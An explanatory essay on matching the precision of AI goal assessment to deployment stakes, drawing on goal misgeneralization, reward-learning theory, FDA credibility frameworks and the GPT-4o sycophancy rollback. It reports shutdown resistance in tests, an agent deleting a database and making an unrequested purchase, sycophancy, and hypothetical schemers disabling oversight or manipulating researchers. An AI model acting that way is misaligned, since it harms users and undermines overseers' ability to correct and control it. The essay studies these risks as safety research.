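# How deployment stakes and affordances determine how precisely an AI system's goals must be assessed

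## Background: goals, affordances and the decision to deploy

In AI safety, goal assessment means working out what a trained system's behaviour is organised to bring about. Developers have good reason to do this before release, because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that merely fails. After testing a system and watching what it does, they are usually left with several accounts of its goal that all fit what they saw. How much this uncertainty matters depends partly on where the system will work and what it can do there, and researchers differ on how a developer should respond to it.

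The same language model can be deployed as a chat assistant or as an agent. As a chat assistant, it only returns text to a person, who must carry out any action that follows. As an agent, it might work on a task for days, hold credentials to a company's accounts, run code, and get little review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its Claude models, gives the definition used here, that an agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents.

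The agent in this example has much more autonomy than most real agents had when Anthropic collected its data, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, and even the 99.9th percentile was only a little over 45 minutes at its peak. Of the individual tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its wider customer traffic, 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% seemed to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and they cover only one provider. Experienced users did give Claude Code more autonomy, though. Newer users let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%, although they also interrupted it more often.

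### What it means to attribute a goal

Training adjusts billions of numbers in a language model until its outputs score well. Because nobody writes the model's goals in directly, people have to work out afterwards what its behaviour tends towards. A goal here means what a trained system's behaviour is organised to bring about, whether or not anyone intended it.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two philosophical accounts that make sense of talk about an AI system's goals without requiring us to examine its internals. Dispositionalists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behavioural dispositions, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett emphasise whether an observer can interpret the behaviour as rational given some set of beliefs and desires. The paper's example is a simulated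 character, run by a language model, whose initial description included planning a Valentine's Day party. The character had many conversations that day, and little connects them unless they are explained by its plan for the party.

Some researchers have tried to turn this into a measurement. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a proposal by MacDermott and colleagues to score a system's goal-directedness by how well an assumed utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) predicts its behavior. It also reports Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that such methods work poorly when goals are coarse or underspecified, when there is uncertainty, and when several agents interact.

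Goals are also hard to infer because behaviour depends on both goals and beliefs. Someone watching a dog near unattended food can assume the dog wants it and infer the dog's beliefs from what it does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that with language models, both the goal and the belief are often uncertain. It also notes that conversation gives observers little to check a model's words against, because a model that only talks takes no separate actions that might contradict them. An agent takes more such actions, but a developer who deploys a chat assistant as an agent may be relying on a record that is almost entirely conversation.

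### Why several goals fit the same tests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the standard small example, an agent trained to play CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The agent's behavior in training therefore fit two goal hypotheses, or candidate accounts of its goal: "reach the coin" and "move right". When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still played well, and the paper distinguishes this from capability failures, where the agent dies or gets stuck.

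*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. This works only if developers already suspect that the coin's position needs varying, which is easy to spot in a toy game. A general-purpose language model is used in so many kinds of situations that its testers may never think of the one that matters.

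In a more recent case, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism when told partway through a set of maths problems that they were about to be shut down. That could reflect a drive to survive or an effort to finish the maths. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team read the reasoning of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model and then rewrote the instructions to make clear that complying with shutdown took priority. With the clearer wording, Gemini and two OpenAI models stopped resisting shutdown.

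This is decent evidence against a strong survival drive, which should have persisted when the wording changed. The models may still have a weak one that their tendency to follow instructions outweighs, as the team accepted in the comments on the post. One commenter thought the contrast was irrelevant, because a system that reasons from "I have a task" to "I must not be switched off" is worrying wherever the task came from. A later study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models differed substantially in their tendency to resist, which also varied with the strength, clarity and placement of the instruction, so a conclusion about one model under one prompt may not hold for other models or prompts.

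Knowing the goal would not remove the problem entirely. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to maximise a known health outcome that also depends on blood pressure. The system has learned exactly how often each result follows each treatment, and its observers know these frequencies too. Then some patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. The observers may not be able to predict which treatment the system will choose for these patients.

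Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of the world that agree on every observed frequency but disagree about the changed setting. Their equations imply that under one model, treatment 1 succeeds with probability 0.8 and treatment 0 with probability 0.2. Under the other, treatment 1 succeeds with probability 0.4 and treatment 0 with probability 0.8. A system with the same goal and the same past behaviour would therefore choose treatment 1 under the first model and treatment 0 under the second, and observing it for longer in the original clinic cannot show which it will choose. Bellot and colleagues also prove when an observer can rule out a decision in a changed environment, which depends partly on how often the new condition already occurred in the observations. A chat assistant's record will contain few cases, if any, in which it had working credentials and a weekend without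 supervision.

For advanced models the rival hypotheses are less tidy than a coin and a wall. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes three kinds of motivation that training could favour equally:

- a "fitness-seeker" aims at reward, or at whatever else gets its way of behaving selected in training;
- a "schemer" aims at long-term power and performs well in training as a means to it;
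- a "kludge" is a patchwork of proxies that happened to score well, such as flattering the user or hardcoding answers to test cases.

In the idealised picture, all of these motivations produce the same training behaviour, including reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring). They would lead to different behaviour if a model had the opportunity to disable oversight systems. The list is theoretical and does not show how common each motivation is in actual models. Its author also thinks it omits something important, namely how a system's own reflection might change its motivations.

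### Affordances, permissions and propensities

The effects of a system's goals depend on its affordances. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) uses this term for the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access. Credentials and lasting memory are also affordances. The chat assistant has almost no affordances beyond a person who reads its output. The agent has many, and some let it gain others. For example, a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate computing resources to itself or widen its own access.

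Permissions are what a system is authorised to do with its affordances. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report on how humans might lose control of AI systems, describe a system that can access a social media site and read posts but has no permission to publish. A system can also have permission to publish but no access to the site.

How a developer withholds a permission makes a large difference. Blocking the action in software also removes the affordance, while an instruction leaves the system able to act and relies on its tendency to comply. Stix and colleagues mention two incidents in which an instruction did not prevent the action. An AI system deleted an entire database despite being told not to modify the code, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

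A tendency of that sort is a propensity, which Sharkey and colleagues define as a system's tendency to express one behaviour over another. Their example is GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, which usually refused to produce harmful content even though people who circumvented its safeguards showed that it could. Stix and colleagues define a propensity as what a system tends to do under real deployment conditions. By that definition, one model could have different propensities as an assistant and as an agent because the conditions differ. Under either definition, a propensity is not itself a goal, since different goals can produce the same propensity. A system that habitually refuses harmful requests might aim to avoid harm or to avoid whatever its trainers punished.

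According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to examine model propensities and affordances, as well as capabilities, as sources of risk.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

"Can the model do this?" is ambiguous until someone says with what affordances. Sharkey and colleagues split the question up.

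Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A trained chatbot in cold storage still has the absolute capability to chat. Contextual capabilities are what the system can do right now, with the affordances it has. If a system could browse the web but has no internet connection, web browsing is one of its absolute capabilities but not one of its contextual ones. Reachable capabilities also include what the system could do after obtaining more affordances, starting from those it has now. In the paper's example, a model cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, so six-digit addition is a reachable capability because the model can find an online calculator.

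Giving a model new affordances enlarges its contextual and reachable capabilities but does not change its absolute ones. The chat assistant and the agent could have the same absolute capabilities but very different contextual ones. Reachable capabilities are harder for a developer to assess, because a list of the agent's tools does not show what further affordances it could gain by using them. The chat assistant's reachable set is also somewhat larger than its contextual one, because the people it talks to have affordances of their own and could give it some.

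Sharkey and colleagues count prompts and attached databases as part of an AI system, along with the model, and these can change what the system is able to do. A model with no skill at cyberattacks might acquire some from a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's input) that contains documentation for attack software. A developer who turns a chat assistant into an agent usually rewrites the prompts too, so the agent may be a different system even if the model is unchanged.

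### Resolution and required confidence

A deployment can demand two distinct things of a goal assessment, resolution and confidence. An assessment with finer resolution can tell apart goals that are more alike. The required confidence is how improbable an unacceptable goal must be before deployment is justified. Here, a goal is acceptable if its expected loss in the given deployment stays within the tolerance for that deployment.

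Confidence and resolution can come apart completely. Suppose a tester runs the CoinRun agent through another thousand levels, all with the coin at the far right. Call the results D. She becomes steadily surer that the agent is after the coin or the right-hand wall, and not, say, wandering about. Between those two hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives

P(coin | D) / P(wall | D) = [P(coin) / P(wall)] × [P(D | coin) / P(D | wall)].

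Both goals predict the same results, so the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Running the agent on a single level with the coin in the middle would change the odds, but if the agent sometimes makes mistakes, one run might leave her only fairly sure which goal it has.

A deployment can likewise require more confidence on a coarse question about an agent's goals than on a fine one. A developer might want near-certainty about whether the agent would ever use its credentials to lock out its owners, but settle for a good guess about whether it favours tidy code over fast code.

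Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give resolution a mathematical form. They study methods that infer a reward function, a numerical score for what happens, from data such as demonstrations or preferences. Often several reward functions fit the data equally well, however much data there is. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate, and g(R) the thing someone wants to compute from it, such as the best course of action. The data are good enough for that purpose if, for every pair of reward functions,

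f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

For the data to be sufficient, any two goals they cannot distinguish must lead to the same result in the intended use. Skalse and colleagues call the amount of ambiguity a use allows its ambiguity tolerance, and they observe that identifying the reward function uniquely is often unnecessary. If the coin is at the far right of every level the CoinRun agent will ever play, the tester does not need to determine which goal the agent has, but the same data are insufficient if the coin might be elsewhere.

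Let f be a language model's test results, and g the consequences of its goal once people are using it. The tests are the same for the assistant and the agent, but g changes. Two goals might lead to identical replies in a chat window but quite different uses of a credential that nobody monitors.

The analogy is loose. The theorems concern idealised environments with finitely many states and assume a known rule linking reward to behaviour, but nobody has shown that a language model maximises any fixed reward function. The condition also requires identical outcomes, whereas a developer can usually accept goals whose outcomes differ a little, as long as the expected loss is tolerable.

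Developers could respond to these demands in at least three ways. One is to match the assessment to the deployment, requiring only as much resolution and confidence as each use needs. They could then deploy the chat assistant after a rougher assessment than the agent would need, and would reassess a system when it gained new affordances, in line with the audits that Sharkey and colleagues recommend.

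Another view is that the model should be assessed once, to the standard its most demanding deployment would require. The chat assistant would then have to meet the agent's standard, even if nobody currently planned to give it tools.

Advocates of restriction want to limit where an AI system works, what it can reach and what it may do, so that less depends on its goals. Stix and colleagues base their framework of deployment context, affordances and permissions on this idea because researchers do not yet agree on which capabilities and propensities lead to a loss of control.

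## The case for matching the assessment to the deployment

Developers assess a model's goals to make a decision, usually whether to release it for a particular use. The argument for matching the assessment to the deployment is that a more precise assessment is worth doing only if it could change that decision.

Suppose a developer can't tell whether a model aims to help its users or to win their approval. If people only use it to draft birthday messages, the developer can release it without finding out, because the two goals would rarely produce different messages and any differences would do little harm. If the model will run a company's accounts for a week, the developer needs to find out, because a model that aims to win approval has a reason to hide its mistakes.

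Thorough tests can also be dangerous. Sharkey and colleagues warn that some evaluations amount to "gain-of-function" work, in which testers deliberately draw out dangerous behaviour in a controlled setting. These experiments become riskier as systems get closer to being able to copy themselves or deceive their evaluators. Testing every system this way would mean taking that risk even for uses that could do little harm.

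A narrow deployment may also be easier to assess well. A tester can show that a system is able to do something dangerous by seeing it happen once, but showing that the system tends not to do it requires a representative sample of the settings it might encounter. Sharkey and colleagues think this is much harder because there are so many possible settings. A billing assistant encounters far fewer of them than a general-purpose agent. The assistant's developer might get good evidence about how the model handles bills while knowing little about what it would do elsewhere.

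### Auditing in proportion to capabilities and affordances

Sharkey and colleagues treat absolute capabilities and affordances as separate dimensions and argue that the level of auditing should rise when either increases. A strong model limited to a chat window would need more scrutiny than a weak model with the same limit, and still more once it had tools.

One of Sharkey and colleagues' main recommendations is to audit any decision to expand a system's affordances. They use "expand" to include giving the system to more people, connecting it to new software, loosening its guardrails, some kinds of training, and adding scaffolding (programs that pass a model's outputs to further copies of the model so that they can work through a longer task). A model that learns from live conversations with the public can affect people before its official release, so the researchers regard the line between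 training and deployment as only a rough guide to what a system can affect.

Under one proposal, developers would release a system in stages, perhaps to trusted evaluators first and to the public last, with an audit before each stage. A developer whose chat assistant had passed an audit would need another before connecting it to users' email, and a third before letting it spend users' money.

The two dimensions become harder to separate for very capable systems. Such systems are attractive to thieves and might be able to copy themselves out of the developer's control, so they may end up with affordances that nobody chose to give them. Sharkey and colleagues also imagine a dangerous system that can only interact with the world through a terminal, which researchers use to talk to it. If it were capable enough, it might manipulate them into giving it internet access. An assessor who rated this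 deployment by its single terminal would badly underrate it. The developer can still match the assessment to the deployment, but this saves very little work, because a deployment limited to a terminal needs almost as much scrutiny as any other.

### When later training can correct mistakes

In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) describes situations in which a developer could safely know less in advance. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

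When each mistake does little harm, developers do not have to anticipate every tricky case. The system may behave badly for a while when it meets something unfamiliar, but its developers can train it on the new cases until it adapts, and the total harm in the meantime is small.

Christiano makes this more precise. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the developers can retrain on what happened. Over T decisions, the target is for the system to do worse than a comparable aligned model by at most

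O(ρk√T),

which means some fixed constant times ρk√T.

If the constant is 1, no decision can cost more than $1, and retraining lags by 100 decisions, then the total shortfall after a million decisions is at most $100,000, or ten cents per decision. After a hundred million decisions, it is at most $1 million, or one cent per decision. The maximum total keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of decisions.

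To see why retraining might achieve this, let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of giving output y at time t and then acting as an aligned model would from that point on. Write yₜ for the system's actual output and y*ₜ for the aligned one. Then

Uₜ(yₜ) = Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁),

because both sides describe the same history: the actual output at time t, followed by aligned behaviour. When we add up the single-decision losses Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ), the terms in between cancel and leave exactly the total shortfall. The developers can therefore treat a long-run loss as a series of small ones and train against each of them. For one well-behaved class of problems (convex ones), there is a proof that the standard training method keeps the sum within a limit proportional to √T. Neural networks fall outside this class, and Christiano offers only heuristic reasons to expect something similar for them.

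The argument fails once a single action can be catastrophic. Suppose an agent holds credentials that let it destroy records worth $10 million. With the same delay, the limit after a million decisions is $1 trillion, which is too high to be reassuring. Christiano says the limit is meaningful only if ρk, the total damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Retraining also requires that the developers still control the process. An agent that could corrupt its training data or lock out its owners might do so before they could correct it.

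The delay k also matters, because a system that makes hundreds of decisions a minute, or runs as thousands of copies, will make many more decisions before its developers can react. A deployment can therefore stop being low-stakes by becoming faster or larger, even if each action is as trivial as before.

Even when stakes are low, the developer needs to know what good behaviour looks like. Christiano introduced the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good training objective, and his argument assumes this problem has been solved. If users reward flattery, retraining on their ratings will produce more of it. Christiano also accepts that a long run of small decisions can be dangerous, since a situation might deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. A chat assistant that gave millions of people slightly slanted political advice might never produce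 a conversation that looked alarming. The developer can accept a rougher assessment before release only if someone can notice this kind of drift afterwards.

### Why a better-aligned model can carry more risk

Developers cannot necessarily relax their assessments as their models become better behaved, because the risk from misalignment can still rise. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model's *System Card* (2026) calls it the best-aligned model Anthropic has trained by essentially all available measures, but Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk from misalignment as higher than for previous models, though still very low.

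Anthropic compares the model to a mountaineering guide to explain how it can behave better and still pose more risk. An experienced guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs. Similarly, people give a more capable model harder work and wider access, which can add more risk than its better behaviour removes. A model that misbehaves half as often but does ten times as much damage each time is five times as risky.

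According to the risk update, Anthropic would consider serious harm very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything they did. It would be more concerned if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. In that case, the likelihood of harm would depend on how prone the models were to misbehave and how closely people monitored them.

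A propensity that is tolerable in a chat assistant may be intolerable in an agent, so no degree of good behaviour is enough for every deployment. This supports matching the assessment to the deployment. Anthropic acted on something like this principle before using the model widely itself. It was concerned about damage to its own infrastructure, so it held a 24-hour alignment review, its first of this kind, before making an early version widely available inside the company.

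Climbers trust a guide on a hard route partly because the guide has a good record on easier ones, and it is reasonable to think that caution on one mountain carries over to another. It is much less clear whether a model's good behaviour in narrow uses carries over to wide ones.

### A precedent from medical engineering

Engineers who simulate medical devices already have a procedure for matching the evidence for a model to the model's intended use. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a verification and validation standard for deciding how far to trust a computer model, such as one that predicts how the bone around a hip implant will change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises the standard.

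According to *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021), an engineer first states the question of interest, which is the decision or concern the model will help address. The engineer then defines the context of use by specifying exactly what part the model will play and what other evidence will count, such as bench tests or patient data.

The engineer next rates the model risk, which combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model contributes to the decision compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. The model risk determines how credible the model must be, and the engineer plans the tests accordingly. Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its predictions with real measurements. The engineer also judges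 applicability, which is how closely the test conditions resemble the context of use.

The aim is to be credible enough for the intended use. Viceconti and colleagues note that a more precise model is not necessarily more credible, because a complex model usually needs more parameters, some of which may be very uncertain.

A context of use can also determine how large an error is acceptable. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* simulates blood flowing through a channel of varying width to determine whether the stress on the blood is low enough to avoid damaging red blood cells. The tolerable error depends on how close the predicted stress is to the damaging level. If the prediction is a tenth of that level, an error of 50% doesn't change the answer, but if it is 95% of that level, an error of 10% could. How precise a goal assessment must be depends on the deployment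 in much the same way.

#### Two drugs, two levels of model risk

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies these ideas to AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, and works through two hypothetical examples.

Drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants an AI model to pick out low-risk participants, who will go home instead. The choice will be based only on the model, so model influence is high. Decision consequence is also high, because someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction where no one can treat it properly. Together, these make the model risk high.

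Drug B is an injectable that comes in vials, and an AI model inspects images of the vials to check that they contain the right amount. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so decision consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from every batch, which makes model influence low and brings model risk down to medium.

A mistake would be serious in both cases, but the ratings differ because Drug B's manufacturer has another way to catch one. Similarly, a language model that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor who then examines the patient has less influence than an agent that prescribes treatment by itself. But if the doctor accepted every suggestion, the model would have as much influence as if it worked alone. When a person is part of the process, the FDA asks developers to evaluate how the person and the model perform together.

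For a low-risk model, the FDA may ask for very little information. For a high-risk one, it may ask for full details of the model, its data and its testing, and it expects stricter performance criteria. If the evidence is inadequate, the company can test more rigorously or add data, but it can also reduce the model's influence by bringing in other evidence, introduce controls, change its modelling approach, or revise or abandon the proposed use. Similarly, matching the assessment to the deployment lets a developer who cannot get enough evidence about an agent's goals give the agent a more limited role.

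#### Where the precedent stops

The guidance is a non-binding draft, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that turnover at the top of the agency has made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. V&V 40 is better established, but it has limits even within medicine. It was written with models that engineers can check against bench tests in mind, and FDA's *Workflow for Assessing the Credibility of Patient-Specific Modeling in Medical Device Software* (2025) acknowledges difficulties in applying it to patient-specific models validated with clinical data.

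Goal assessment is further away still, because validation requires an independent measurement to compare the model with, such as the amount of liquid in a vial, and nobody has one for a language model's goal. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* also points out that V&V 40 guides users on how rigorous their testing should be but doesn't give step-by-step instructions for doing it. A similar standard for AI agents could require a very precise assessment that a developer might have no way to carry out.

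The vial inspector also cannot interfere with the manufacturer's batch tests. An AI agent might be able to disable the checks that justified its low rating, and a misaligned one might have a reason to. Such an agent partly controls its own context of use. Matching works best when the system has no such control. Otherwise, the assessor has to rate the deployment by what the agent could turn it into.

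### Who rates the stakes

The main objection to matching is that it depends entirely on the rating, which is hard to get right and easy to bias. Developers often don't know how people will use a system, and Sharkey and colleagues note that users can add their own scaffolding. Developers also benefit from a low rating because it means fewer tests and an earlier release. Even in engineering, where the quantities are measurable, the nozzle researchers call the decision that a model is sufficiently validated "often subjective".

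Defenders of matching can reply that the developer doesn't have to decide alone. Under the FDA's approach, both the company and the agency judge model risk, and the agency encourages companies to discuss their ratings with it before testing. Either side can conclude that the evidence is insufficient. The FDA also wants companies to rate decision consequence without considering how they will use the model, so a company can't use the model's small role to justify rating a dangerous decision as minor.

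Sharkey and colleagues similarly want external auditors as well as internal ones, partly to align the auditors' incentives with the public interest. They add that evaluations have little point without enforceable plans for responding to worrying results, such as by blocking the deployment. An auditor who can only advise would do little to restrain a developer in a hurry to deploy.

This reply deals with self-interest better than with ignorance, since an outside auditor may be no better than the developer at foreseeing how people will use a new system. Auditing each expansion helps, because the rating only has to hold until the next expansion, and the auditor can revise it based on what has happened so far. It helps much less when the first step is irreversible. For example, once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can give the model new tools without asking. For this reason,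 Sharkey and colleagues would require a developer to show that the risks are sufficiently small before publishing the weights.

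## Which goal differences matter when a system gains tools, credentials and time

A developer can match the assessment to the deployment only if they can say which mistakes about the model's goal would be harmful there. If the model writes birthday messages, almost no harm comes from thinking its goal is to help when it is actually to win approval.

L_D(g) is the expected loss if a system with goal g acts in deployment D. The expectation covers everything that might happen there, including rare events such as the system obtaining a password it was never meant to have. It also depends on the system's abilities, since a clumsy system with a terrible goal may do little damage. Loss is measured relative to what the same system would have caused with the intended goal, so the intended goal has a loss of zero, and mistakes the system would make even with that goal are not counted.

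Each deployment also has a tolerance, t_D, which is the largest expected loss the developer will accept. A goal is acceptable in D if

L_D(g) ≤ t_D.

If a developer can only deploy a system or not deploy it, two possible goals need to be distinguished only when one is acceptable and the other is not. Otherwise, the decision is the same whichever goal the system has. How confident the developer must be is a separate question, which depends on how large and how reversible the losses are.

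An assessment needs to distinguish two goals when one is acceptable in a given deployment and the other is not, which has little to do with how different they sound. "Do what is intended" and "do what is intended, but avoid shutdown" differ by one clause, yet only the first might be acceptable. Two aims with nothing in common might both be harmless, in which case the assessment doesn't need to tell them apart. A deployment requires a more precise assessment when some acceptable goals are very similar to unacceptable ones.

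### Five goals in two deployments

The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer has two possible uses for one model. One is a public chat assistant. The other is an agent that spends several days moving a company's records to a new database. The agent has administrator credentials, automated checks on its output and hardly any contact with people. After testing, five hypotheses about the model's goal remain.

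| Goal | Expected loss in chat (tolerance 1) | Expected loss as agent (tolerance 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended: do what is intended | 0 | 0 |
| Approval: win the user's approval | 3 | 0.5 |
| Completion: finish the task whatever the constraints | 0.2 | 40 |
| Survival: do what is intended, but avoid shutdown | 0.1 | 15 |
| Hidden aim: pursue a concealed long-term aim | 0.5 | 1,000 |

In chat, the approval goal does the most harm because every conversation is a chance to flatter someone, and some people act on flattering advice. The other goals can do little harm there because a chat has few constraints to break and soon ends anyway, and a hidden aim can only work through whoever reads the replies. Those goals matter more in the database job, where the system has almost nobody to flatter but could bypass access rules, try to avoid being switched off, or use its credentials for other purposes.

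The chat deployment therefore excludes only the approval goal. The agent deployment accepts the approval goal and excludes completion, survival and the hidden aim.

One division of the goals refines another if it separates every pair of goals that the other separates. Neither the division for the agent nor the one for chat refines the other. An assessment that sorted the goals perfectly for the agent would group the intended goal with approval, while a perfect assessment for chat would group it with a hidden aim that could cause 1,000 units of damage. A developer who wants one assessment for both uses must separate three groups: intended, approval, and the remaining three goals together.

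Neither list of acceptable goals contains the other. This matters more than the fact that neither division refines the other, which is true of any two different yes-or-no divisions. With the numbers in the table, a model could pass the agent's assessment and then do three times the tolerated damage in chat. If the agent's tolerance were 0.4, it would exclude approval too, and any model fit for the agent would also be fit for chat. People presumably have a case like this in mind when they suppose that chat needs a coarser version of the agent's assessment. They are wrong for the numbers in the table, but they may be right in many real cases.

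Both uses also require developers to distinguish fairly similar goals, but which goals matter depends on the use. A chat system that aims to help people and one that aims to please them usually give the same reply, so the chat developer has to look for the unusual cases where the replies differ. The agent's developer has to distinguish the intended goal from the same goal combined with a reluctance to be switched off, and may see no difference in behavior until somebody tries to switch the agent off.

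Several of the numbers are open to dispute. If a model with a hidden aim could persuade even a few readers to give it access to their accounts, 0.5 might be too low for chat. If the agent reported each day to a manager who judged it by its own summaries, it might hide failures to win approval, and the loss of 0.5 could rise above the tolerance. A real developer would have wide ranges rather than the table's single figures. The grouping also depends on having only two options. A developer who hopes to retrain the model and try again would want to know which of the three excluded goals it has, because the remedies might differ.

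### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered the chat half of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was "overly flattering or agreeable", as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put it. This behavior is usually called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines it as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, which is close to the approval goal.

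According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and, more seriously, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but combined badly. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

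Before release, the company had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and the company also checked potentially frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. It tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but this could hardly have exposed the problem, because a helpful model and an approval-seeking one would both get approving ratings, and the approval-seeking one might get more. As with the extra CoinRun levels, more data of this kind would not have distinguished between the two hypotheses.

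Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision. The company said it would treat problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch.

The episode is good evidence that tests for graver dangers can miss a distinction that matters in a chat deployment. It is weaker evidence about the model's goal. OpenAI attributed the behaviour to its reward signals and did not claim that the model was aiming at approval, and a collection of agreeable habits could have produced the same replies. This uncertainty hardly affected the decision, because any goal that led to those replies would have been unacceptable in ChatGPT.

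OpenAI also had time to recover because the model was deployed in chat. The rollout finished on a Friday, staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday, and the full rollback began on Monday and took about a day. If an agent had deleted the wrong records on Friday afternoon, rolling back the model would not have restored them.

### Rewards that agree in one environment and diverge in another

Four of the five goals cause so little loss in chat that a developer might never see them lead to different behavior there. Research on reward learning formalizes versions of this problem, in which an observer learns a reward function in one environment and then relies on it in another.

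Suppose that in a test environment, half of all payments clear and half bounce. One reward function gives 1 for a payment that clears and 0 for one that bounces, and a second gives the reverse. The expected reward for sending a payment is 0.5 under both. If waiting is worth 0.4 under both and nothing else is at stake, an agent maximizing either function would send the payment, so an observer could never tell from its choices which function it has. In the live system, 90% of payments clear. Sending is now worth 0.9 under the first function but 0.1 under the second, so an agent maximizing the second would wait.

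Skalse and colleagues prove a very general form of this, which holds for any true reward function and any two environments. Whatever expected rewards we choose for the actions whose results differ between the environments, some other reward function yields those rewards in the second environment and fits the behaviour in the first exactly as well as the true one. Where the environments differ enough, the learned reward is "essentially unconstrained" in the second. The proof requires that rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, as they did with the payments. If rewards depend only on the current state and the action, they can't be chosen freely in this way.

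Transfer can still fail without it. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) considers rewards of the simpler kind and defines a recovered reward as ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each one, an agent that pursued it optimally would fall short of the best achievable result under the true reward by at most ε. This condition has nearly the same form as L_D(g) ≤ t_D, with ε as the tolerance.

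In their example, there is a good state and a bad state, and an expert receives a reward of 1 for each step in the good one. In one environment, the next state is bad three times in four whatever the expert does. In another, it is bad one time in four, except that one action in the bad state makes a bad next state slightly more likely. Because the expert's choices barely matter in either environment, its behaviour looks almost random. The opposite reward, which penalises the good state, therefore explains the behaviour almost as well as the true one. In a third environment, an agent in the good state can choose whether to stay, and one trained on the reversed reward would tend to leave.

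The two training environments in this example differ enough to satisfy a condition that earlier work established for observers who know the expert's behaviour perfectly. Real observers have only a finite number of demonstrations, and a slight difference between environments does not help them much. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove two guarantees for this more realistic case. With accurate enough learning, a reward that fits experts in at least two sufficiently different environments will transfer to any environment, while one learned from a single expert will transfer to environments close to the original. Rewording a chat assistant's prompt might keep the environment close in this sense, but giving the assistant administrator credentials probably would not.

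In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how developers can choose which environments to observe an expert in. They measure how much the best behaviour in an environment changes when the reward changes in a given direction. If it doesn't change at all, no number of demonstrations in that environment will reveal that part of the reward. Their method first observes the expert in every available environment. Once its estimate of the reward is reliable enough, it repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information about the parts that are still poorly known. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. But the best behaviour in a new environment may depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments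 reveal, and more demonstrations in those environments won't remove the resulting error.

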